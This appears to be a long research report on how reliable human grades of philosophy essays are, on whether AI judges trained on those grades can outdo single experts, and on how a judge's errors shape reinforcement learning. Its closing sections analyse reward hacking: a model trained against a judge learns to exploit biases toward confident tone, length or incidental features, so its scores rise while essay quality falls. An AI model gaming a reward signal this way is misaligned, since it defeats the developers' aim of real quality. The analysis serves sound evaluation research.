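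Subtracting each grader's average can distort the marks if the texts aren't assigned at random. An instructor who teaches the weakest students will have a low average without being severe, and the correction will inflate those students' marks. The usual solution is to have every grader mark a common set of texts and estimate severity from those. Referees can't easily do this, but a commenter on Daily Nous suggested an alternative for the referee who had rejected almost all of about 50 papers. The referee could tell the editor about this record and say roughly where the new paper ranks among the others. Even if a referee rejects nearly everything, it helps the editor to know that a paper is "better than 90% of what I have refereed".

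### Rubrics and training

Rubrics and training are meant to reduce the effect of individual reactions by getting graders to look for the same things and weigh them the same way. Measurements showing that they do this are surprisingly hard to find.

Sievers (2023), in *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, divided 135 first-year psychology students among three grading methods and had them grade the same 30 short essays on the validity of admissions tests. In the group that used a detailed rubric with eight criteria, a single grader's reliability was 0.39 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.54). In another group, which saw only a short list of criteria and gave one overall mark, it was 0.45 (0.34 to 0.60). The intervals overlap, so the rubric may not have made agreement worse, but grading with it took longer, an average of 51 minutes compared with 32.

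That time could have gone to more graders. Five people giving overall marks would need about 160 minutes and have a combined reliability of 0.80, while three people using the rubric would need about 153 minutes and reach 0.66. The students were not experts in the subject or in grading, and Sievers suspects that the long rubric tired them. Experienced philosophers might benefit more from one. Sievers also cites earlier studies in which detailed criteria improved agreement and others that found no difference.

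Szafran's two panels suggest that training can matter a great deal, but that a fixed amount of it does not guarantee reliable scores. Each panel had two training sessions of about two hours, in which members scored four practice papers and discussed the results. The weaker panel's reliability was still only 0.09 when judging whether a paper suited its audience and purpose. Szafran recommends measuring agreement during training and continuing to train until agreement is good enough, or rewriting the rubric if it never is.

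If training leads graders to agree on a bad reading of the criteria, though, their independent errors become a shared one, which averaging can't remove. The same can happen with discussion, but is less likely when graders double-check their marks alone. Marks from experts who took no part in the training or discussion would help to reveal the problem.

### Choosing the better of two texts

In comparative judgement, graders see two texts at a time and choose the better one instead of giving marks. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) explain in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that a grader's severity then makes no difference. The results are still affected by each grader's reactions to particular texts, chance variation on the day, and errors that graders share.

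A statistical model turns the choices into scores. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives text A a score a and text B a score b, and sets the probability that a grader prefers A at

e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Two texts with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A text that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the graders' choices.

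Reported reliabilities for comparative judgement are high. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education research. The median reliability was 0.91 by the most common measure, scale separation reliability, which estimates the share of variance in the scores that is not due to statistical error. The median was 0.79 by a more transparent measure, which splits the graders at random into two groups and correlates the two sets of scores. This second figure understates the reliability of the whole group's scores, because each set uses only half of the data. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 raises it to about 0.88.

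These figures are not comparable with the 0.3 or 0.4 of a single grader. In Sievers's third group, 43 students made 30 comparisons each, and the scores from their pooled choices had a reliability of 0.95. The 0.45 for overall marks is the reliability of one student's marks. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 48 students who gave overall marks has a reliability of about 0.98. Sievers acknowledges that the measures differ, and the study gives no reason to think that comparing is more reliable than marking when the same number of people do it.

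Some of the highest reported reliabilities are inflated by adaptive pairing, which saves time by matching texts that have done about equally well so far. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) simulated this method and found reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. This is probably because a text that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other winners. Even if it beats only half of them, the model still ranks it near the top, and it is rarely compared with the weak texts that could show the ranking is wrong.

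Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing, but 0.82 when graders compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Choosing between the two studies' methods by reported reliability would therefore have favoured the adaptive one, which was, if anything, slightly less valid.

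*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) reports that scale separation reliability may also be too high when graders apply different standards to the same texts. Comparing random halves of the graders may not reveal this, because each half contains a similar mix of standards, so studies using comparative judgement also need to measure agreement between traditions separately.

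The time experts need depends on how many comparisons each text requires. Kinnear and colleagues think ten per text are generally enough, while *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41. For 100 essays, 41 each would mean 2,050 comparisons, since every comparison covers two essays. Sievers's students took about a quarter longer to make 30 comparisons than to give 30 marks, and the difference would probably be larger for essays of several thousand words. The scores are also only relative, so the best essay in a batch could still be poor. That matters less if the judge will only rank a model's essays on one question. Otherwise, a developer can add a few essays of known quality to the batch.

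### Asking graders to predict each other

Among other questions, Chappell proposes asking referees whether most other experts would share their verdict or whether there is room for reasonable disagreement. Chappell would also ask them how likely the paper is to change the mind of a well-informed but undecided reader. In the comments, Chappell explains that the purpose is to have referees stop to consider whether others might reasonably accept a premise that they themselves reject.

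Asking graders to predict other experts' scores is meant to remove the graders' own particular reactions, and it adds almost no work. Suppose a grader gives an essay 50 but expects other experts to give it 65. If the grader knows that they have little patience with this kind of argument, 65 could be the better estimate of the consensus score. Whether graders can make such predictions accurately is an empirical question that Chappell's proposal leaves open. The referee who rejected nearly everything, for example, believed that colleagues agreed. A developer could test graders' predictions by comparing them with the marks that other experts give.

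Graders should give their own mark as well as predicting their colleagues' marks. If everyone reports only what they expect others to think, their answers may agree closely because they all know the conventional view, and any error in that view will remain. The grader who gave the Descartes essay zero for plagiarism might have predicted, correctly, that most colleagues would give it about 60. Recording only that prediction would have left out the plagiarism, which was the most useful thing any of the ten graders noticed.

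### Many texts or many graders

A developer with money for 1,000 gradings can have 1,000 texts graded once, 100 texts graded ten times each, or something in between. The best choice depends on whether the labels are for training a judge or testing one.

When training a judge, it's often better to collect one grade for each of many essays than several grades for each of a few. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches this conclusion for cases where examples are cheap and labels are expensive, provided that the labellers are good enough. Suppose that half of the essays answer the strongest objection, and the judge has to learn how many marks this is worth. Other differences between essays add a variance of 1, and graders' errors add another 1. With 1,000 essays graded once, the variance of the judge's estimate is proportional to 2 / 1,000. If the same number of grades is used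 to grade 250 essays four times each, averaging cuts the variance from graders' errors to 0.25, but the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1.25 / 250, or 5 / 1,000, which is two and a half times as large. Grading more essays works better here because it averages out the other differences between essays as well as the graders' errors.

The case depends on graders' errors being independent, and they aren't if one person does most of the grading, as Cooper did for the critiques. It's better to assign essays at random to many graders, with enough essays shared between graders to estimate how harsh each one is.

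Testing is different, because you can't tell from a single grade whether a mismatch is the judge's mistake or the grader's. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to real ratings of things like toxic comments. They then simulated human raters and two AI models, one that matched the humans and one that was slightly worse, and checked how much data it took to detect the difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

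Five to ten ratings per item, which is more than most test sets have, were often too few. Even with 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 ratings of each when they measured the gap between the models' average ratings and the humans'. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could help. But the best balance depended on the measure. In their simulations, when they counted the items on which one model came closer to the humans, it was better to have more items and fewer ratings of each.

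Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita and colleagues dropped this assumption, since the same people usually rate many items and their habits don't average out as more items are added. The tests then needed more data. For a set of toxic comments that people had rated in batches, the smallest number of ratings that could detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment was best for accuracy against the majority verdict, while 20 were best for measuring how closely a model matched the whole spread of opinion. A developer testing whether a judge reflects disagreement among philosophers therefore needs more graders per text than one checking only pass-or-fail verdicts. These numbers all come from crowd ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and safety, so they are a rough guide to philosophy at best.

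Developers can also decide how many grades to collect for each text. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which labels were likely to disagree with the majority and did not collect them. On two sets of images, this saved over 35% of the repeat labels and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. But the method is designed to preserve the majority's answer, so it cannot credit a dissenter who is right.

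Whether to spend more on ambiguous texts depends on what the labels are for. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) recommends setting highly ambiguous items aside when money is short, because the goal is to get as many labels right as possible and the money spent on one hard item could settle several easy ones. The best policy in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) spends more on comparisons where people disagree, because the goal is to rank language models precisely and another opinion helps most where opinions vary. For a philosophy judge, setting ambiguous texts aside would remove many of the contested questions, and the remaining labels would look more reliable partly because the hardest cases were gone.

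With 1,500 gradings, a reasonable plan might be to grade 1,000 essays once each for training and have ten people grade each of another 50 for testing, with contested questions in both sets. If a single grade has a reliability of 0.3, the test labels would have a reliability of about 0.81. The ten test graders should come from several traditions, and some of them should not grade any training essays, so that the test can reveal errors the training graders share.

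## Whether a judge can be more reliable than the experts it learned from

A judge that learns from single grades with a reliability of about 0.3 may be more reliable than those grades. The opposing view is usually stated as the agreement ceiling, the claim that a judge cannot agree with experts more than they agree with each other.

Many researchers in language processing have assumed that agreement between human annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that assert this, one of which treats agreement as setting "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six cites a source, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is the slightly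 weaker claim that human agreement approximates an upper bound.

The claim is false, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### One set of errors or two

Suppose that each expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5 and that experts' errors are independent. Half of the variance in an expert's scores then comes from the consensus score and half from that expert's errors. Two experts' scores share only the consensus part, so they correlate at 0.5. A judge that gave every essay its exact consensus score would correlate with each expert at √0.5, or about 0.71, because only the expert's scores would contain errors.

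For an imperfect judge, let r be the reliability of one expert's score and j the correlation between the judge's scores and the consensus scores. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, then

correlation between two experts = √r × √r = r

correlation between the judge and an expert = j × √r

An expert's correlation with the consensus score is √r. So the judge correlates with experts more strongly than they correlate with each other exactly when j is greater than √r, that is, when the judge correlates with the consensus score more strongly than a single expert does. The judge's marks could still be consistently too high or too low, since marking every essay ten points lower would not change j.

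Dividing the judge's correlation with individual experts by √r, where r is the experts' correlation with each other, gives j, the judge's correlation with the consensus score. If experts correlate with each other at 0.5 and the judge correlates with them at 0.6, j is 0.6 / 0.71, or about 0.85. The consensus score then accounts for 72% of the variance in the judge's scores (j²), compared with 50% for an expert's. The judges that scored answers to cultural questions were less reliable than a single human by this measure, with a j of about 0.61, compared with about 0.69 for each human.

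The judge's measured correlation with any one expert still can't exceed √r, because j can't exceed 1. Journal referees have an average reliability of 0.34, so even a perfect judge would correlate with a single referee at only 0.58. A developer who measured a correlation of 0.55 might conclude that the judge was mediocre when it was nearly perfect.

The cap can be higher if the judge has learned one expert's habits and is tested against that expert. Suppose that 50% of the variance in an expert's scores comes from the consensus, 30% from lasting personal reactions and 20% from random day-to-day variation. A judge that reproduced everything except the random variation would correlate with this expert at √0.8, or about 0.89, but with another expert at only about 0.56. A judge that reproduced only the consensus would correlate with the other expert at about 0.71. The general rule therefore holds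 only if the test labels come from experts who didn't supply the training labels. This matters for a dataset like Cooper and colleagues' critiques, where one person gave most of the ratings.

Averaged labels need a different comparison. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives one for essay scoring, where the test label is usually the average of two graders' marks. If one mark has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67, and a perfect system would correlate with it at √0.67, or 0.82. A system as reliable as one grader would correlate with the average at √(0.5 × 0.67), or 0.58, which is higher than the correlation of 0.5 between the two graders. A system that scores 0.55 therefore exceeds the agreement between graders but is still less reliable than a single grader.

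Uto checked this with simulated scores from 0 to 10 for 1,000 essays, measuring agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each mismatch by the square of its size. When the graders' errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, agreement between two graders was 0.48, but agreement between their average and a system that gave the true scores was 0.80. The gap almost disappeared when the standard deviation was 0.5, with figures of 0.97 and 0.98.

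The labels for philosophical critiques in Cooper and colleagues' expanded dataset have a reliability of about 0.72, and most are one person's rating. By the same arithmetic, a judge as reliable as one expert would score roughly 70 out of a possible 85. Claude Opus 5 scored at least about 56, so it may or may not be as reliable as one expert.

### What a model can learn from two noisy annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the ceiling with simulations. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two simulated annotators answered yes or no to each item, saying yes with probability

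1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An item with x = 0 gets a yes 50% of the time, and an item with x = 1 gets a yes 73% of the time.

Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no answers, on 1,000 items. One annotator had labelled the first 500 and another had labelled the last 500. The model and both annotators then labelled the same 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, about the same as the 0.17 for journal referees. The model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35.

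The model does better because it learns that yes is the more likely answer whenever x is above 0, and then always predicts yes for those items. For items with x = 1, it agrees with each annotator 73% of the time. The annotators agree with each other only 61% of the time, because either of them may give the less likely answer. Since both annotators follow the same rule, we can think of them as one person labelling the test items twice. So a model can also agree with an expert more often than the expert agrees with their own earlier verdicts.

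Agreement between the annotators did help to predict how well the model would do, since the model tended to agree with them less in repetitions where they happened to agree less with each other. Richie and colleagues suspect this makes the ceiling seem plausible.

They then made the simulation more realistic by changing three things, in 27 combinations with 400 repetitions each.

First, they gave the annotators different thresholds, so that one said yes more readily than the other. The model's lead over the annotators grew, because it learned a threshold between theirs. Suppose one instructor passes every essay above 55 and another every essay above 65. They disagree about every essay between those marks. A judge that passes essays above 60 disagrees with the first instructor only about essays between 55 and 60, and with the second only about those between 60 and 65. It therefore agrees with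 each instructor more than they agree with each other, but this doesn't show that 60 is the right pass mark.

Next, they made the annotators consistent enough to agree with each other at kappas of 0.6 or 0.7, which are common in real projects. The model could still outperform the annotators.

The third change was worse for the model. The annotators now also responded to a second feature that the model never saw. When this feature had a quarter of the weight of the visible one, the model still outperformed the annotators in every combination, including one that Richie and colleagues consider especially realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the annotators and slightly different thresholds. When the hidden feature had half the weight, the model did worse than the annotators in one case, where they were at their most consistent and had the same threshold.

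These results assume a model that always gives the likelier answer. When Richie and colleagues made the model as random as the annotators, it lost in seven of the 27 combinations, including five of the nine in which the hidden feature had half the weight. A judge whose score for the same essay changes from run to run is closer to this noisy model, so averaging several of its scores makes sense.

Even at half the weight, the hidden feature accounts for only a fifth of the variance in what the annotators respond to, and a judge of philosophy may miss much more than that. By the general rule, a judge that captures 80% of the variance in the consensus score can beat experts with a reliability below 0.8. If the experts are referees with a reliability of 0.34, a judge could miss nearly two thirds of the variance and still beat them. Beating very noisy experts is therefore a weak achievement, and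 what the judge misses could be whether the argument works.

Some real systems have also beaten human agreement. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 of them in six papers, on tasks such as picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting heart attacks from health records. Their median performance was 0.84, against a median human agreement of 0.75. These systems show that beating human agreement is possible but not that it is common, because Boguslav and Cohen went looking for counterexamples. Most of the systems they examined fell short of human agreement, and the median performance across all the systems was 0.64.

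Some of these comparisons were also easier to win than others. In one competition on clinical notes, many systems scored at least as high as the agreement between two annotators. Only a few scored higher than the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels. The second comparison is fairer, since developers usually train and test systems on the adjudicated labels.

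All of this evidence concerns agreement with people, but *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) mentions an older result about accuracy. In 1970, Goldberg found that a model trained to imitate experts' predictions could predict better than the experts. As in the simulations, the likely reason is that the model keeps the experts' rule and drops their inconsistency.

### Sixty years of automated essay scoring

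Researchers in automated essay scoring have long compared machines with human graders in this way. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history. In 1966, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade correlated with human graders at 0.71 to 0.78. In 1997, a system that compared new essays with already graded ones reached 0.90, which matched the agreement between humans. By the accepted standard, a system should agree with human graders at least as well as they agree with each other.

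By the general rule, a system that meets this standard when compared with single marks is at least as close to the consensus score as one grader is. The standard is too easy to meet when the system is compared with averaged marks, for the reason Uto gives.

According to Perelman (2024), Mark Shermis, a dean at the University of Akron, presented a paper in April 2012 claiming that machines graded essays as well as expert human graders. The university's press release added that the software was sometimes "more reliable". That could mean that its scores were closer to the consensus, or only that it gave an essay the same score every time.

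Automated scoring is much easier to set up with language models, because a teacher can give a general-purpose model a rubric instead of training a specialized system on graded essays. Tian and colleagues tested four such models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on answers from the Massachusetts state tests. They gave each model the question, the official rubric and sample answers at different score levels. Agreement with human graders was substantial in mathematics and science, especially for the larger models, but varied in English. Philosophy essays are more like the English answers, so the good results in science probably don't carry over.

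There is less evidence about university work. Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, graded 463 master's-level exam answers and gave the same grade as the teacher 30% of the time. We can't interpret that figure without knowing how often a second teacher would have given the same grade. ChatGPT also gave more middling scores and fewer extreme ones than the teacher. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if a single mark is unreliable, the best estimate of the consensus score is closer than that mark to the average across all answers. A good judge's scores should therefore be less spread out than one expert's.

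### Correcting a judge's score for noisy labels

Raw agreement mixes the judge's errors with the graders' errors. A statistic called PRMSE, for proportional reduction in mean squared error, tries to separate them:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared distance between the judge's scores and the consensus scores) / (variance of the consensus scores)

Nobody can observe the consensus scores, but if two graders mark the same essays independently, their disagreements show how large their errors are. When the graders are equally severe, the error variance of one mark is half the average squared difference between their marks.

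Suppose that single marks have a variance of 100 and that the graders' errors account for 50 of it, so the consensus scores have a variance of 50. Suppose also that the mean squared difference between the judge's score and one grader's mark is 60. Subtracting the 50 due to the grader's error leaves 10 for the judge's error, so PRMSE is 1 − 10 / 50, or 0.80. Without the correction for grader error, the result would be 1 − 60 / 100, or 0.40.

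To compare the judge with an expert, we should first shrink the expert's marks towards the average to allow for their unreliability. The adjusted marks have a PRMSE equal to r, which is 0.50 here, so this judge is clearly more reliable than one expert.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, showed how much it matters to correct for grader error. They simulated 10,000 answers with known true scores, and graders whose correlation with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. When they compared the same automated scores with the average marks of different pairs of graders, the correlation was 0.69 for the least consistent graders and 0.86 for the most consistent. PRMSE, which corrects for grader error, stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80.

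The system's lead over human agreement was misleading too. It was about 0.05 with steady graders and about 0.30 with erratic ones. When Loukina and colleagues used this lead to rank several systems, each tested on different graders, some nearly perfect systems came out below mediocre ones. A judge's wide lead over human agreement may therefore mainly reflect how erratic the humans were.

PRMSE can also be negative if a judge does worse than it would by giving every answer the average score. Tian and colleagues cite a value of −0.62 for language models that scored short answers without training examples.

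Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating the statistic from at least 1,000 answers with two marks each, or perhaps 500 if the graders correlate above 0.65. With 100 answers and erratic graders, some of their estimates were around 1.6, although the statistic has a maximum of 1. The expanded dataset of philosophical critiques has only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at most 679 critiques can have a second rating.

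PRMSE also assumes that graders' errors are random, average out to zero and don't depend on the text. Assigning essays to graders at random helps with the first two, but the third assumption is doubtful in philosophy, because graders probably disagree more about some essays than others. Loukina and colleagues leave open how well PRMSE works in that case.

### When a judge beats the experts at the wrong thing

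These calculations cannot reveal an error that all the graders share, because the consensus score contains it. In the earlier example, where graders' errors correlated at 0.2, shared error limits the judge's advantage over a single expert but does not remove it. True quality would account for 83% of the variance in the scores of a judge that matched the consensus exactly, compared with 50% for a single expert.

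The advantage can disappear if the judge learns the shared error more easily than the quality. Suppose that 15% of the variance in each expert's marks comes from the quality of the argument, 25% from a liking for polished prose that all the experts share, and 60% from errors of their own. Suppose also that polish and argument quality are unrelated in these essays. Two experts' marks then correlate at 0.40. A judge that measures only polish, and does so perfectly, correlates with each expert at √0.25, or 0.50. It exceeds the agreement ceiling and is closer to the consensus score than one expert is. But its scores have no correlation with the quality of the argument, while an expert's marks correlate with it at √0.15, or about 0.39.

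Essay scoring shows that this is a real danger. Page distinguished the qualities that make an essay good from the measurable features a computer uses in their place. The features can match the qualities in ordinary essays but fail to match them when writers try to exploit the difference. NCTE, an American association of English teachers, summarises a 2001 study called *Stumping e-rater*, in which specialists wrote essays to fool a scoring program. Human graders were within a point of each other 92% of the time, but the program was within a point of them only 65% of the time, and it more often scored too high than too low. Some of the essays it gave the top mark just repeated whole paragraphs or reused key phrases from the question.

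Modern language models are much harder to fool with repeated paragraphs, but they can still respond to things that human graders don't. Researchers at the testing company ETS, whose work Tian and colleagues cite, found that ChatGPT scored essays lower than human graders did on a six-point scale, by 1.1 points for Asian American students and 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. The 0.9 points common to all these groups are severity, which leaves the order of the essays unchanged. The extra 0.2 points for Asian American students can change the order, and a developer could easily miss this when looking at overall agreement.

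A judge also needs enough labels to learn from. In Richie and colleagues' first simulation, the model had 1,000 labels and only one feature to learn about. If a judge instead had to learn how experts weigh 50 unrelated features, using ordinary regression on 100 essays with one grade each, the variance of its errors would be about the same as a single grader's, so it would be no more reliable than one expert. With 1,000 essays, the variance would be about a twentieth of a single grader's. A language model already contains a lot of information about essays and might need fewer labels. But Uto notes that when there are plenty of graded essays, smaller models trained on them still tend to beat large language models given few or none.

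Random errors in the training labels do little harm if there are enough labels. Loukina and colleagues cite a study in which a system trained on labels from several non-experts did better, on average, than one trained on a single expert's labels. One person's consistent habits affect what a system learns more than several people's unrelated mistakes do.

If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, the judge may be better than the experts without the developer being able to tell. Suppose two judges correlate with the consensus score at 0.95 and 0.75. When they are tested on single grades with a reliability of 0.3, their correlations fall to 0.52 and 0.41. The better judge still scores higher on average, but the gap has shrunk by almost half, and a small test could easily reverse the order. In simulations by Loukina and colleagues, the uncorrected measures stabilised only after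 at least ten more ratings of each answer.

### Certifying a judge without true answers

For yes-or-no verdicts and other categorical judgements, Xu and colleagues propose a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average human annotator, even when nobody knows the correct answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the average annotator's highest, the model is more accurate.

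How often human graders agree limits how accurate they can be. Two graders who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as both are right. If one grader's being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Under that condition, if two equally accurate graders agree 64% of the time, each can be right at most √0.64, or 80%, of the time. Xu and colleagues also give a stricter limit for small groups of graders with different accuracies.

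The model's rate of agreement with the graders' majority verdict sets a lower limit on its accuracy. When the two agree, either both are right or both give the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If so, the model gives the right answer when the majority is wrong at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake, so its accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement. Under this assumption, a judge that matched the majority on 85% of essays would be right on at least 85% of them, which would make it more accurate than graders whose accuracy can't be above 80%.

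Xu and colleagues first tried this on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, in which ten people picked the most common colour or shape. The correct answers were known, and both assumptions held. On the harder task, shapes, people were right 54% of the time on average, and 59% of the time when another person was right. When the combined human answer was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89% of the time and the weaker one 58%. The method needed answers from more than four people for colours, and more than six for shapes, to show that the stronger model was better than the average person.

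They then applied the method to published results on language tasks. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator's accuracy could be at most about 88%, or 90% by the stricter limit, and the best model matched the majority 92% of the time. For rating the sentiment of a text in five categories, the human limit was 66% and the best model reached only 59%, so the method couldn't certify it. The method's confidence score for the best model on the sentence task was above 99.9%, which allows for the limited number of test items but not for the chance that the assumptions are false.

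The second assumption is the weak point for a judge trained on expert labels. Suppose the referees all come from one tradition, and half of the papers challenge something they were all taught. Each referee is right 30% of the time on those papers and 80% of the time on the rest. That makes each referee right on 55% of papers overall, and two referees agree on 63% of them, so the upper limit on their accuracy under the method is 79%. A judge trained to always give the verdict of a very large panel of these referees would match the majority every time, so its accuracy under the method would be 100%. But it would be right on only half of the papers, fewer than a single referee.

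Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true answers to check the assumptions. A developer could do this for some parts of philosophical writing by planting an invalid inference or a misquotation in a good essay and seeing whether the judge notices it when most graders don't. On contested questions, nobody can supply the true answers, so the developer would have to accept the second assumption without testing it.

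## What a judge's errors do to the model being trained

A judge can be closer to the consensus score than any single expert and still be a poor reward. Developers measure its accuracy on existing essays, but training produces new essays and favours those the judge scores highly. The effect of its errors therefore depends on whether they change from one scoring to the next or recur whenever an essay has a certain feature.

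Suppose a judge gives an essay 68 when its consensus score is 62. If the same judge might have given it 57 on another run, the six extra points are luck, and similar essays will lose points about as often as they gain them. But if the judge adds six points to every essay that opens with a bold claim, the model will learn to open its essays that way.

### Random error mostly slows learning

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that random errors that average zero don't change the expected direction of a basic reinforcement learning update. The errors do make each update less precise, so the model needs more scored essays to learn the same thing.

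A developer can reduce this kind of error by scoring each essay several times and averaging the scores. Suppose a single score has a reliability of 0.3, and writing an essay costs four times as much as scoring it once. For a fixed budget, the updates are most precise when each essay is scored about three times, which makes their variance a quarter lower than scoring each essay once. If writing were free, it would be best to score each essay only once.

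Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random error does when the reward is a simple pass or fail. The outcome depends on

J = share of good answers that pass − share of bad answers that pass

If J is above zero, good answers gradually replace bad ones. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. A judge that passes 70% of good essays and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.3. The model learns about 30% as fast from this judge as from a perfect one when half of its essays are good. If we take the human graders' verdicts as correct, Opus 4.5's lenient verdicts on counterexamples have a J of about 0.4.

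The slowdown gets worse towards the end of training. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the remaining share of bad answers by three quarters if the judge is perfect, but only by half if the judge sometimes fails good answers.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. They also predict that training with a noisy judge eventually leads to the same accuracy as training with a perfect one, but the training runs were too short to confirm this.

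*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches a less comforting conclusion, that noise weakens the learning signal and leaves the model at a worse end point. One possible reason for the difference is that developers usually penalise a model for moving far from where it started, and Rad and colleagues' basic equations leave this penalty out. In a simple version with a penalty of weight β, training stops changing the model when

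final odds of a good essay = starting odds × e^(J/β)

Suppose that half of the essays are good at the start and β is 0.25. Training with a perfect judge raises the share of good essays to 98%, but training with a judge whose J is 0.3 raises it only to 77%. The developer could get back to 98% by cutting the penalty β to 0.075. That is sensible if the judge's errors are random, but if they aren't, a weaker penalty lets the model move further towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

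### Picking the best of 16 essays

The difference is easiest to see when a judge picks one essay from a batch. Suppose that a model writes 16 essays whose quality follows a normal distribution. The best of them is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the model's typical essay, and a perfect judge would always pick it. If the judge's scores have a reliability of r and its errors are random, the essay it picks is better than average by

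√r × 1.77

With a reliability of 0.3, the gain is 0.97, so even a very noisy judge produces more than half of the possible gain. Averaging several scorings recovers much of the rest.

Suppose a judge has no random error. Quality accounts for 30% of the variance in its scores, and confident tone, which is unrelated to quality in this batch, accounts for the other 70%.

| Judge | Scorings per essay | Average gain in quality |
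|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1.77 |
| 30% quality, 70% random error | 1 | 0.97 |
| 30% quality, 70% random error | 4 | 1.40 |
| 30% quality, 70% random error | 16 | 1.65 |
| 30% quality, 70% confident tone | Any number | 0.97 |

If each essay gets only one score, the last judge looks exactly as good as the noisy one. But averaging repeated scores doesn't help the last judge, because it gives an essay the same score every time. A developer who tested it only by repeating the scoring would measure its reliability as a perfect 1.

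The essay the judge picks is also 1.48 standard deviations more confident than average, which matters when the developer trains the model on the winning essay and repeats the process. A model can copy a confident tone from a few examples, but learning a good objection to one argument helps it much less in finding a good objection to the next. Suppose that after each round the model keeps 90% of the winner's advantage in tone but only 10% of its advantage in quality. Its essays then become 1.33 standard deviations more confident per round but only 0.10 standard deviations better.

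Added confidence can make the essays worse, because a confident essay may leave out objections. If each standard deviation of added confidence lowers quality by a tenth of a standard deviation, the essays get slightly worse every round, and after ten rounds their quality has fallen by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, even though their scores have risen throughout. The noisy judge, whose scores began with the same correlation with quality, would have improved the essays by about 1 standard deviation over the same ten rounds.

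A judge's bias toward a feature that an essay either has or lacks does less damage to the ranking than a bias toward length or confidence. If the judge gives six extra points for opening with a bold claim, the bonus stops affecting the ranking once every essay opens with one, and the judge can again pick out the better essays. But the model can always make an essay longer or more confident, so those biases can keep distorting the ranking.

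### How experts' random errors become a judge's habits

Much of the disagreement among experts is random, but it can still harm the model being trained. The model is trained only on the scores of a judge, which learned from a limited number of the experts' marks. Any chance errors in those marks are now fixed in the judge.

Suppose that experts don't care whether an essay uses the first person. A judge learns from 100 essays with one mark each, half of them in the first person, and the marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average marks of the two halves will typically differ by about 2 points by chance, because some essays were better and some had more generous graders. The judge may learn this difference as if it were the experts' preference, and then apply it to every essay it grades in training. With 1,000 essays, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.6 points.

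Such small errors can add up because essays have many features, and the model being trained can change all of them. Suppose there are 50 features that experts don't care about, each present in half of the 1,000 essays and unrelated to the others. If the model adopts every feature that the judge overvalues and drops every one that it undervalues, its average score rises by about 13 points, more than the standard deviation of the original marks, even though the essays are no better. A language model's existing knowledge of essays should make it less prone to these errors as a judge than a simple statistical model, but it also has biases it didn't learn from the experts.

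More labels therefore help training even when the judge already agrees well with experts on ordinary essays. Splitting the labels between two judges and averaging their scores is little better than training one judge on all of them. But with two judges, the developer can see when a new style raises only one judge's scores, a sign that the model may be exploiting an accidental preference of that judge. Comparing the scores won't reveal preferences that both judges share.

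### When a good average hides a bad exception

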